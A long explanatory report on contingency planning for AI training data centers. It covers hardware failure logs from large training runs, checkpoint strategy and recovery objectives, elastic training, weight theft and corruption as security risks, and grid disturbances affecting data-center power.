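# Contingency planning for sabotage, theft and outage at AI training facilities

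## Training facilities, how they fail, and the parts of a contingency plan

A contingency plan for an AI training facility sets out what the people responsible will do if the facility stops working, if someone steals the model being trained there, or if the computation goes wrong without anyone noticing. These facilities are data centers, industrial buildings full of computers, where companies such as OpenAI and Meta (AI labs) train their largest models. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. This continuous computation, called a training run, lasts weeks or months, and throughout it the lab depends on an expensive facility that it cannot move. A thief could copy the weights during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

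### How a training site works

The computation runs on accelerators, specialised chips of which the graphics processing unit (GPU) is the best known. A large model does not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so engineers divide it, along with the training data, among thousands or tens of thousands of them. In each training step, every accelerator computes corrections to the weights from its share of the data, the accelerators exchange these corrections over the network, and all of them update the model together before the next step begins. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average step length of about 20 seconds on a very large cluster at Meta.

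If one accelerator never joins the exchange, the others wait for it. Wang (2026) points out in *SCOUT* that the first chip to report the delay may be a healthy one. An ordinary data center runs many unrelated programs, so a dead server there stops only about one server's work. In a synchronous run, where all the chips work in lockstep, a dead server idles the whole cluster, and Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues propose dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model, so that the healthy replicas can continue while the damaged one restarts. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. The design helps with broken chips, but not with a fault that hits every replica at once, such as the loss of the site's power.

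The need for fast exchanges also shapes the building. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each rack at the company's Fairwater data centers holds up to 72 GPUs, and a single network can join hundreds of thousands of them. On Meta's cluster, the delay between GPUs in different buildings is about 30 times the delay within a rack. Designers therefore pack the machines tightly, and Microsoft built on two storeys to shorten the cables. According to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft has also begun to connect sites in different states so that several can work on one job. A second connected site gives planners somewhere to resume a run after a disaster at the first, but a run spread over both can stop because of trouble at either.

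Storage systems feed data to the accelerators and receive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the full state of the run. Resuming a run requires more than the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other checkpoint contents, including the optimizer state (running averages that steer each correction), the state of the random-number generators and the step counter. Meta's engineers also save the run's position in the training data. The same guide recommends keeping a fast copy on a drive inside the server and a second, slower copy on durable shared storage. *GoCkpt* (2025) explains that traditional methods of saving checkpoints halt or slow the accelerators while the data leaves them.

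After a fault, operators or software must find the broken part before the run can restart from a checkpoint. How much has to restart depends on the fault. *MoFa* (2025) describes a scheme in which software restarts only the affected processes if possible, moves work off the faulty machines if necessary, and reschedules the entire job if the cause is unknown.

Electricity normally comes from the public grid. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) explains that batteries, known as an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually carry the load when the grid fails, and diesel generators take over if the failure lasts more than a couple of minutes. Microsoft's Atlanta data center, however, has no on-site generators, UPS or duplicate power feeds for its GPUs. It relies on a grid connection that Microsoft rates at 99.99 percent availability. That allows an average of about 53 minutes without power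 a year, but a single outage could still last several hours if it followed a long period without one. Leaving out the backup equipment is a reasonable saving if the training run can resume from a checkpoint.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. A Fairwater rack draws about 140 kilowatts, enough for 140 American homes by Pilz and Heim's rule of thumb. Liquid in a closed loop carries the heat from the chips to a large chiller plant. Industrial control systems run cooling equipment like this, along with power distribution, fire suppression and door access. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a think tank, lists these control systems among the things a hostile state could attack.

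### Three kinds of loss

Information security specialists distinguish availability, confidentiality and integrity. At a training site, a loss of availability means the run stops. A loss of confidentiality means someone obtains the weights or the lab's methods. A loss of integrity means the run continues but produces a corrupted model. No single plan works for all three, as an example of each shows.

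Suppose a power transformer burns out and the site loses electricity. The outage is obvious, no one has gained anything from it, and the last checkpoint is sound. Staff should restore power or move the training run to another site, load the checkpoint and continue as quickly as possible.

Suppose an intruder with stolen credentials copies a checkpoint. The training run continues, and restoring a backup would not help because no files are missing. Staff cannot make the checkpoint secret again, but they have to cut off access, preserve the logs, find out which files were taken and decide whom to tell. To do this they may have to halt a run that is working normally, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates that decision.

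The example of corruption comes from a Meta run in which 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues traced the fault to one machine that had been computing wrong values, an error known as silent data corruption because the hardware doesn't report it. Restoring a checkpoint in haste after such a fault is dangerous. Wang warns that a checkpoint can be a perfect copy of a state that is already corrupt, so restoring the newest one may bring the damage back, while restoring a much older one throws away good work. For a job on 512 GPUs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests saving every 5 to 10 minutes and keeping the last three checkpoints, so the oldest is never more than half an hour old. At Meta, numerical faults took from several hours to several days to investigate, by which time all three checkpoints would probably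 contain the error.

Measures against one kind of loss can make another more likely. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that a checkpoint is both the means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. Storing an additional copy in another city protects the run against fire but also adds a place from which the model could be stolen.

### What a contingency plan contains

Security in general tries to keep losses from happening, with guards, access controls, background checks and the like. A contingency plan takes over where these have failed: it settles who decides, which copy to use, where the work resumes and in what order. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, set out how to write one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, published their guide for federal agencies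 as Special Publication 800-34, and private companies may use it if they wish. It has seven steps:

1. a policy statement, which gives the planners their authority;
2. a business impact analysis;
3. preventive controls;
4. recovery strategies;
5. the written plan itself;
6. testing, training and exercises;
7. maintenance.

The impact analysis establishes what depends on the system and how long the organisation can do without it. It produces three quantities. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest total interruption that the owner will accept. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest that a given resource, here the computing cluster, may stay out of action, and it must normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime. Swanson and colleagues define the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point in time before the disruption to which the organisation can recover its data,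 though planners usually express it as the longest period of work they will accept losing.

Suppose a lab plans a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators at one site. Meta's practice gives it a starting point for handling a broken chip. Meta's GPUs write their state to remote storage every 100 steps, or every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step, so an RPO of 40 minutes is realistic, with some allowance for the writing. A synchronous restart takes ten minutes at this scale, so an RTO of 15 minutes would leave five to find the fault. Wang cites a study in which engineers searching by hand needed more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, so the lab could promise 15 minutes only with automatic diagnosis.

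The lab needs separate figures for the loss of the whole site, because "remote" storage may be on the same campus and burn too. It therefore sends checkpoints to distant storage. If each checkpoint is 30 terabytes and the connection carries 20 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the worst case, the site burns just before a new copy has fully arrived, and the lab must use the previous one. If copies start every *T* hours and each takes *d* hours to arrive, the lab can lose up to *T* + *d* hours of work. An RPO of 24 hours therefore requires a new copy at least every 20 hours and 40 minutes. Copying once a day gives an RPO of more than 27 hours.

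For the RTO, suppose the lab can tolerate 30 days of interruption and can use an alternate site with half as many accelerators. Repeating a lost day of work there takes two days. Swanson and colleagues count this reprocessing against the maximum tolerable downtime, which leaves an RTO of 28 days. Even a lab that meets this RTO will finish late. If the fire comes on day 60, the remaining 30 days of work will take 60 days at half speed, and neither objective covers that delay.

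This scheme fits corruption poorly, because all work since the last checkpoint that someone has verified as clean is at risk, even if newer checkpoints exist. The two objectives do not apply to theft.

To decide how long an outage to permit, Swanson and colleagues draw one curve for the cost of an outage, which rises with its length, and another for the cost of recovery arrangements, which falls as the permitted outage grows. They place the optimum where the two curves cross. This is a rule of thumb, because total cost is lowest where permitting one more hour of outage would cost as much as it saves in preparation, and the curves need not cross at that point.

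The third step, preventive controls, overlaps with ordinary security and engineering. The guide's list starts with UPS and generators, which Microsoft left out for its GPUs in Atlanta, and goes on to spare cooling capacity, fire suppression, water sensors, off-site backups and encryption key management. A lab whose site lacks one of these controls can still have a sound plan, but its recovery strategy then has to compensate for the missing control.

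That strategy covers backups, alternate sites and replacement equipment. A cold site offers space, power and connections; a warm site also has some of the hardware; a hot site has all of it, ready to run. A true hot site for the imaginary run would be a second cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and few organisations could leave one idle. It is more plausible to move other work off an existing cluster, which requires an agreement in advance about whose work would be interrupted. Swanson and colleagues warn that several customers may hold contracts for the same commercial site, which may be unable to take them all if a disaster strikes them together. Labs that rent from the same cloud company could face the same problem.

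The written plan then describes three phases: activation and notification, recovery, and reconstitution, in which staff test the restored system and return to normal operation. It states the conditions that trigger it, such as an outage likely to outlast the RTO. It also gives one senior person the final authority to activate the plan and to decide on spending and acceptable risk, and it provides deputies for those who lead the recovery teams. If an engineer suspects tampering at three in the morning during a training run, someone must decide whether to stop 100,000 accelerators or let them run. The plan should name that person, because each hour of hesitation or needless caution is expensive.

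Exercises range from a tabletop discussion of a scenario to a full-scale test in which the organisation moves the system to its alternate site. The guide recommends full-scale tests for the systems whose outage would do the most harm. The equivalent for a lab would be loading an off-site checkpoint on the other cluster and training for some steps. Swanson and colleagues want staff to know their roles well enough to work without the document, because they may not have access to it in the first hours. Maintaining the plan means reviewing it regularly, especially its contact lists, and keeping a copy at the alternate site.

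The guide has a large limitation for this purpose, which is that its strategies address only availability. Swanson and colleagues assign attacks on computer systems to a separate cyber incident response plan, and relocation after the loss of a building to a disaster recovery plan. Those divisions suit a government payroll system better than a training run, where a stall or a strange number may at first look the same whether a chip has failed or someone has interfered. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind, and recommends separate response procedures for the theft of weights, the poisoning of checkpoints and the manipulation of training data. A lab can keep those procedures in separate documents, provided the same people can move between them during the first hour of an incident.

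### The parties to the plan

The lab decides how often to save checkpoints and whether to trust them. The compute operator, the company that runs the data center, controls the doors, the power equipment and the cooling. Sometimes one company does both. In other cases the lab is a tenant. For example, Microsoft operates the Fairwater sites, and OpenAI is among their users. A tenant cannot set a recovery time objective (RTO) for a power failure by itself, because the operator controls the repair.

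The operator depends on electricity and water utilities, which have other customers and set their own priorities for restoring service. Government gets involved when the cause is an attack or when the damage spreads beyond the site. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect essential services, but data centers are not designated as a separate critical infrastructure sector. As a result, according to the American Security Project, no federal agency was assigned to lead a national response to an attack on them as of June 2026, three months after Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. Whatever the law requires, a lab that rents its site should settle in the contract, before the run begins, who may order a shutdown, who preserves the evidence, and who calls the utility and the authorities.

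## Failure logs from large training runs

Several companies have published records of how often their training runs stopped and why. Most come from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Planners can use the failure rates in these records to work out how often to save progress, how many spare machines to keep and how quickly a run can restart.

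### What stopped the runs

The best-known record is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, still exceeded 90 percent. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and only three interruptions required significant work by staff.

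Salpekar and colleagues later gave the same kind of breakdown for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Llama 3 run (419 interruptions) | Later Meta job (678 interruptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | no such category | 122 (18.0%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
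| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| Other | 69 (16.5%) | 158 (23.3%) |

The Llama 3 paper attributes 30.1 percent of unexpected stops to faulty GPUs, but it counts 148 such stops out of 419, which is 35.3 percent, and its counts for all causes add up to 419. With that correction, GPUs and their memory caused 64 percent of the unexpected stops, rather than the published 58.7 percent.

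Faulty GPUs dropped to fourth place among causes of interruption in the later job after Meta fixed specific defects and removed faulty chips more aggressively. The overall rate of unexpected interruptions also fell, from 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day in the Llama 3 run to 2.3 in the later job, counting eight GPUs per server. Although the later job was twice the size, it reached 95 to 97 percent effective training time.

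ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept training productive for up to 97 percent of the time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 175 incidents that the company's recovery software, ByteRobust, resolved during that run, including 20 deliberate restarts to change code or data. A one-month run on the same cluster had 125 incidents, 31 of them deliberate, so unplanned stops came roughly every 8 hours instead of every 14. The shorter run trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, and it needed more custom code. Wan and colleagues say that such code makes restarts and returns to earlier versions more likely. The failure rate of one run may therefore poorly predict that of the next, even on the same machines.

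Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs (its own accelerators) in more than one data center. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour and that the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. About 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks for debugging, so about 89 percent of the time went into new progress. Developers who count repeated steps as useful will report better figures than those who leave them out, so ranking companies by their published percentages would be unwise.

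Estimates of the failure rate at 100,000 GPUs differ almost threefold. The Llama 3 record works out to one failure per GPU every 5.8 years. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs failing independently would stop a run every 30 minutes on average. The rate from Meta's later job gives 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues use 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. An earlier Meta paper, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), projected a failure every 14 minutes at 131,072 GPUs. That is equivalent to 18 minutes at 100,000, so Salpekar and colleagues' figure may come from the older research clusters in that study. The same projection gave 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs, but the Llama 3 run failed considerably less often.

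### From fault to restart

A program that crashes usually leaves an error message within about a minute. A hang, in which the run stops making progress without any message, is harder to notice because the software that carries data between GPUs may wait 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. Hangs made up about a tenth of roughly 55,000 incidents in ByteDance's language-model training jobs over three months. ByteDance's ByteRobust system therefore checks each machine's operating system every 2 seconds, its GPUs every 10 and the network every 30. It also starts an investigation if network traffic stays at zero for ten minutes.

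The next task is to find the faulty machine. Meta's diagnostic tool records which GPUs have joined each exchange of data and works out which are waiting for which. It flags as suspect any GPU that keeps the others waiting. Engineers tested the tool by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs of a few hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs.

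ByteDance accepts less precision in identifying faulty machines so that it can resume training sooner. When a run hangs, its ByteRobust system compares what the program was doing on every machine, finds the outliers and removes the whole group they belong to. In one case it removed six machines, and training resumed on replacements. Engineers then needed several days of stress tests to establish that two of the six had defective GPUs. Doing without four healthy machines wasted far less computing time than leaving thousands idle for those days would have.

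Failures can often be fixed without replacing hardware. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, retrying resolved 23 percent of failures, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9 percent. Removing a machine flagged by routine checks resolved 33 percent.

If a machine has to be removed, the run needs a spare. Without one, Meta's job had to return all its GPUs to the company's scheduling system and request a new set, which could take five minutes. ByteDance keeps "warm standbys", machines that have already passed their checks and loaded the software and then wait at low power. The company estimates each machine's daily chance of failure, calculates how many are likely to fail at the same time, and keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases.

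If each of 1,024 machines has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, about one fails per day on average. Three spares would be enough on about 98 percent of days and four on more than 99 percent, so ByteDance would keep four. Its own figure for a job of that size is also four, or 0.4 percent of the machines. Smaller clusters need a larger share of spares because their failures vary more relative to the average. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the open-source project LLM360 kept four spare servers for 60 in use, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, describes a cluster with three for 60. Google's Ironwood machines consist of blocks of chips called cubes. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains that four jobs of 32 cubes each leave 16 cubes free to replace any that fail.

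The replacement then needs a copy of the training state, which can be slow to load from shared storage. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average, even though the storage system was running at only about a fifth of its maximum read speed. A faster network would probably have made little difference, because much of the delay came from request queues and the software that restored the data.

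Developers avoid much of this delay by keeping recent copies of the training state in the servers' main memory. With ByteRobust, each GPU saves its part of the state to its own server and to a second one. The software chooses a second server outside any group it might remove with the first, so that it does not discard both copies at once. Saving after every step slowed training by less than 0.9 percent. Google used a similar method for its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) credits the in-memory copies with raising goodput, Google's term for the share of time that yields useful progress, from 85 to 97 percent in its largest job.

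Training runs need slower checkpoints as well as in-memory copies. A copy in a server's own memory helps if a program crashes, and a copy in a partner server's memory helps if the whole machine breaks. Both disappear if all the servers lose power, and the run then needs a checkpoint on a drive or in shared storage. If that storage burns too, the run needs an off-site copy.

Once the state is back in place, the GPUs reconnect and repeat any lost steps. Under the scheme in *MoFa*, recovery took 141 seconds on average when software only had to restart a process, 262 when it had to move work to other machines, and 307 when it had to reschedule the whole job. Larger clusters take longer to recover. At Meta, reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart could then take several minutes, instead of the usual 20 seconds.

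A restart can also fail. Lablup examined 12 series of automatic restarts, totaling 73 attempts, and only four series recovered the run. Manual recovery did worse, succeeding in one of eight cases. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without. An operator of a cluster like the one Lablup studied could not meet a recovery time objective (RTO) of 15 minutes, even if Meta and ByteDance recover faster.

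### How often to save

Saving more often reduces the work lost at each failure but takes more time away from training. In 1974, Young published a formula for the best interval between saves, and Daly later refined it to include recovery time.

Let *C* be the time for which saving a checkpoint holds up the run, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), this average holds whatever the statistical distribution of the failures. With one failure every *M*, lost work takes up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total overhead is therefore

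*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

A longer interval reduces the cost of saving and increases the cost of lost work. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero, that is, where −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0. This gives

*T* = √(2*CM*)

At that interval, saving and lost work cost the same, and the overhead comes to √(2*C*/*M*).

In the Llama 3 run, the mean time between failures, *M*, was 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If each save pauses the run for one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, and the overhead is about 10 percent. Meta reported more than 90 percent effective training time even with restarts included, so its saves probably took less than a minute. At 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate per chip, *M* falls to 30 minutes, the best interval falls to about 8 minutes, and the overhead rises to about 26 percent.

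Lablup applied the formula to data from its own cluster, which ran for an average of 56.2 hours between failures. In the longest phase of training, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds. The best interval between saves was 45 minutes, but the team saved every 134 minutes. This raised the overhead only from a minimum of 1.3 percent to 2.2 percent, because overhead changes slowly near its minimum. An interval *k* times the best one multiplies the minimum overhead by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2, so doubling the best interval raises overhead by a quarter and tripling it raises overhead by two thirds. Planners can therefore manage with a rough estimate of the failure rate.

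*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) states that the formula is valid only if failures are far apart compared with the time a save takes. With a one-minute save and a failure every two minutes, the formula gives an overhead of 100 percent, although a real run would still make some progress. The same paper states that the formula assumes a constant failure rate. ByteDance's cluster failed more often towards the end of its long runs, partly because the machines had degraded and partly because engineers had introduced new code. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) states that the formula also assumes software detects errors almost at once, which is untrue of silent data corruption.

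The 26 percent overhead excludes restart time, and a ten-minute restart every half hour takes up a third of the time by itself. Correcting for restart time can lengthen or shorten the 8-minute interval, depending on the formula. For a one-minute save, a ten-minute restart and a failure every 30 minutes, the formula in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* gives 10 minutes, while a version in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives a little over 6. The choice hardly matters, because by the simple formula the overhead at either interval is less than one percentage point higher than at 8 minutes.

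Making each save quicker helps much more. If each save holds up the run for one second instead of one minute, the best interval between saves at 100,000 GPUs is about one minute, and the overhead falls from 26 percent to 3.3 percent. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, in-memory saves with ByteDance's ByteRobust held up training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds each, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a common method that stops the run while it saves.

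Meta can write to remote storage only every 33 minutes because its replicas normally recover from one another. The remote checkpoints are for restarting the whole system. If failures came at random every 18 minutes on average, a run that had to restart from those checkpoints would reach the next one only about one time in six.

### Continuing on fewer machines

A run can avoid most of the waiting through elastic training, in which the healthy machines keep running without the broken one. When hardware failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, the software dropped the affected group of chips, called a slice, and continued at about 97 percent of normal speed until the slice was ready again. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The method rarely failed, but those failures accounted for about half of the time the chips were not computing.

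Meta's replicas serve the same purpose. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that if a failure occurs every 18 minutes and the whole cluster takes ten minutes to restart, effective training time is 44 percent. With 12 replicas, the run stalls for three minutes and then continues on 11 replicas for the other seven, which raises effective training time to 80 percent. (The printed formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but the result is right.) The gain depends heavily on the disputed failure rate, as the same calculation shows for the other two estimates.

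| Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs | Basis | Restarting the whole cluster | Continuing on 11 of 12 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | Meta's figure | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | Llama 3 failure rate | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | Failure rate of Meta's later job | 80% | 93% |

The figures for restarting the whole cluster are too generous because they leave out the work lost since the last checkpoint. The replica figures may also be too generous. They are based on one test with 98,000 GPUs, in which the run stalled for about three minutes when the engineers shut down a replica and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The published total of three minutes seems to subtract 45 seconds for each of two fixes that the engineers had not yet tested at full scale. With the stalls as measured, the 80 percent figure would be about 72 percent.

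Training on fewer machines also means the model learns from less data at each step, which might harm it. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs, using models with three billion active parameters, and found some fluctuation but no lasting damage. But Meta designed the system for much larger models, with 70 to 900 billion active parameters.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) proposes loosening the connection further. Groups of chips called learners each train their own copy of the model without waiting for the others, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 150,000 chips, goodput was 72 percent without elastic training, 88 percent with it and 98 percent with eight learners. At 2.4 million chips, the figures were 18, 40 and 80 percent. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as in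 the Llama 3 run. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the largest model had nine billion parameters.

*SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with redundant computation and reports a gain of 40 to 50 percent in training time in a simulation of 600,000 GPUs. *FailBench* (2026) notes that no published study had compared such methods on the same cluster with the same failures, and proposes a test bench for doing so.

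Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, offers another way to limit the damage because some machines generate attempts at the tasks while others update the weights. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes software that restarts only the group of machines where the fault occurred and keeps the attempts already made. In a test with one deliberate fault every ten steps, restarts took up less than 5 percent of total time, compared with 20 percent under ByteRobust, which restarted everything.

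### Faults outside the logs

All these methods rely on most of the site still working. ByteDance's calculation of spares treats failures as independent, and Wan and colleagues say that several machines very rarely fail at once. But failures are not spread evenly. On Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Operators can remove a server that fails repeatedly, but a fault that hits many machines together is more serious. When ByteDance tested its spares, it included the failure of a network switch that cuts off 32 machines, far more than four spares could replace, and assumed a probability of 1 percent.

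A site-wide power failure would disable the spares as well as the machines they are meant to replace, and would erase every in-memory copy. Meta's run would have to restart from its last remote checkpoint. Replicas in separate buildings could in principle survive the loss of one building. In Meta's large test, the 12 replicas were spread across four buildings, about three in each, but the engineers shut down only one replica.

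The logs are no help in estimating how often a whole site is lost. The Llama 3 table includes three power-supply failures, all in individual servers, and neither of Meta's tables has an entry for the loss of a building. We would expect no such entry in records this short, even if the danger were considerable. If site losses occur at random and at a constant rate, 54 days without one rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above one every 18 days. A hundred such runs without a loss would rule out only a rate above one every five years.

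## Loss of power or cooling: grid reports and engineering studies

Grid operators keep better records of site-wide power problems than AI labs do. The operators' reports cover data centers of every kind and seldom identify which ones were training AI models. But training sites depend on the same power lines, and many use the same backup equipment.

### When data centers leave the grid together

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls repeatedly switched it back on, and the fault recurred each time, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Nearby customers experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, with voltage falling to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The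 grid's protective equipment worked correctly and disconnected no customers, yet demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), all of it from data centers. The drop involved 60 sites, according to Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

The data centers' own equipment had disconnected them. When the voltage dips, a site's UPS takes over, and it normally switches the computers back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Many of the sites also had a control that counts dips. If it counts three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

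A site with diesel generators can keep running through those hours without losing any work. A training site with the same control but only a few minutes of battery would drain its batteries and stop, even though the grid had recovered. The compute operator should check how this control is set, and the contingency plan should name the person who is allowed to reconnect the site.

A much larger disconnection followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighboring states, reports that a line failed at 7:56 a.m. and data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the two losses, so some of the first group may already have reconnected. Operators brought generation and demand back within required limits in nine minutes.

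The data centers in the second wave disconnected because of a disturbance that their neighbors had caused. Two sites in the same part of Virginia could therefore disconnect within moments of each other, even with separate buildings and power lines. An alternate site protects a training run better if it is in another grid region.

From inside a data center, the switch to backup power looks like a success. POWER Magazine points out that the strain on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in the data center's event log.

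### Ride-through and curtailment

Grid regulators want data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances (ride-through) and want some large customers to reduce their consumption on request (curtailment).

A 2025 NERC survey found that few grid companies were ready for data centers. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that the companies' models could not predict how 77 percent of the 33,282 MW of data center load NERC examined would behave in a disturbance. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report back, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring its recommendations.

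A compute operator can still learn from those recommendations what to expect. NERC wants grid companies to collect each site's UPS settings, the fastest rate at which its demand can change, and the voltage and delay at which it reconnects. It also wants them to test each site with the computers installed, if possible raising and lowering the voltage by 10 percent, and to do a new study when a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine is converted into an AI training facility. All of this should be done before a training run starts, because a full-load test or a change of UPS settings could interrupt the run. NERC also recommends fault recorders, which would help investigators determine whether a disturbance began on the grid or inside the site.

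In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft standards apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC had earlier considered a threshold of 20 MW. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. According to PJM's account of the July event, this first round will set no minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to cover in 2027. A site that opens before then may have to change its protection settings later, possibly during a training run.

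Texas has developed its own rules. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, recorded five sudden losses of more than 100 MW between October 2023 and October 2024. One of its engineers presented proposed ride-through requirements at a February 2026 conference held by NERC (2026). By November, the first facilities built to the new Texas standard were about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, an opinion piece by the head of the energy company ON.energy (Cooper, 2026). Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, requires large new sites, generally those of 75 MW or more, to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency.

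In reply to NERC's alert, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that grid rules should reflect the technical limits of the equipment and not single out one industry. The point about equipment has some merit, because a dip to 25 percent of normal voltage can stop a computer without stored energy to draw on. But Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the July event that the data centers were disconnecting too early, in response to a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

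Curtailment disrupts a training run less than a blackout does, because it usually comes with some warning and need not be total. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) cites an experiment in which a large cloud facility cut its power use by 25 percent for three hours and still met its service guarantees. If training slows in proportion to power, the same cut would set a run back by 45 minutes. A lab could make the cut by limiting the power of every chip, or by pausing one of several replicas if its software allows that. It should test the method beforehand.

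### Why training strains the grid

Training also disturbs the grid when nothing has failed. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA explain that GPUs draw close to their maximum power while they compute, but little more than idle power while they exchange results. Because all the GPUs in a cluster work in lockstep, their demand rises and falls together.

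*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates how much grid demand swings when NVIDIA H100 chips cycle between full power, at 700 watts each, and idle, at about 100. Because the power supplies lose 10 percent of the electricity they draw, demand swings by 667 watts per chip, or 67 MW for 100,000 chips. The cycle can repeat every one to ten seconds.

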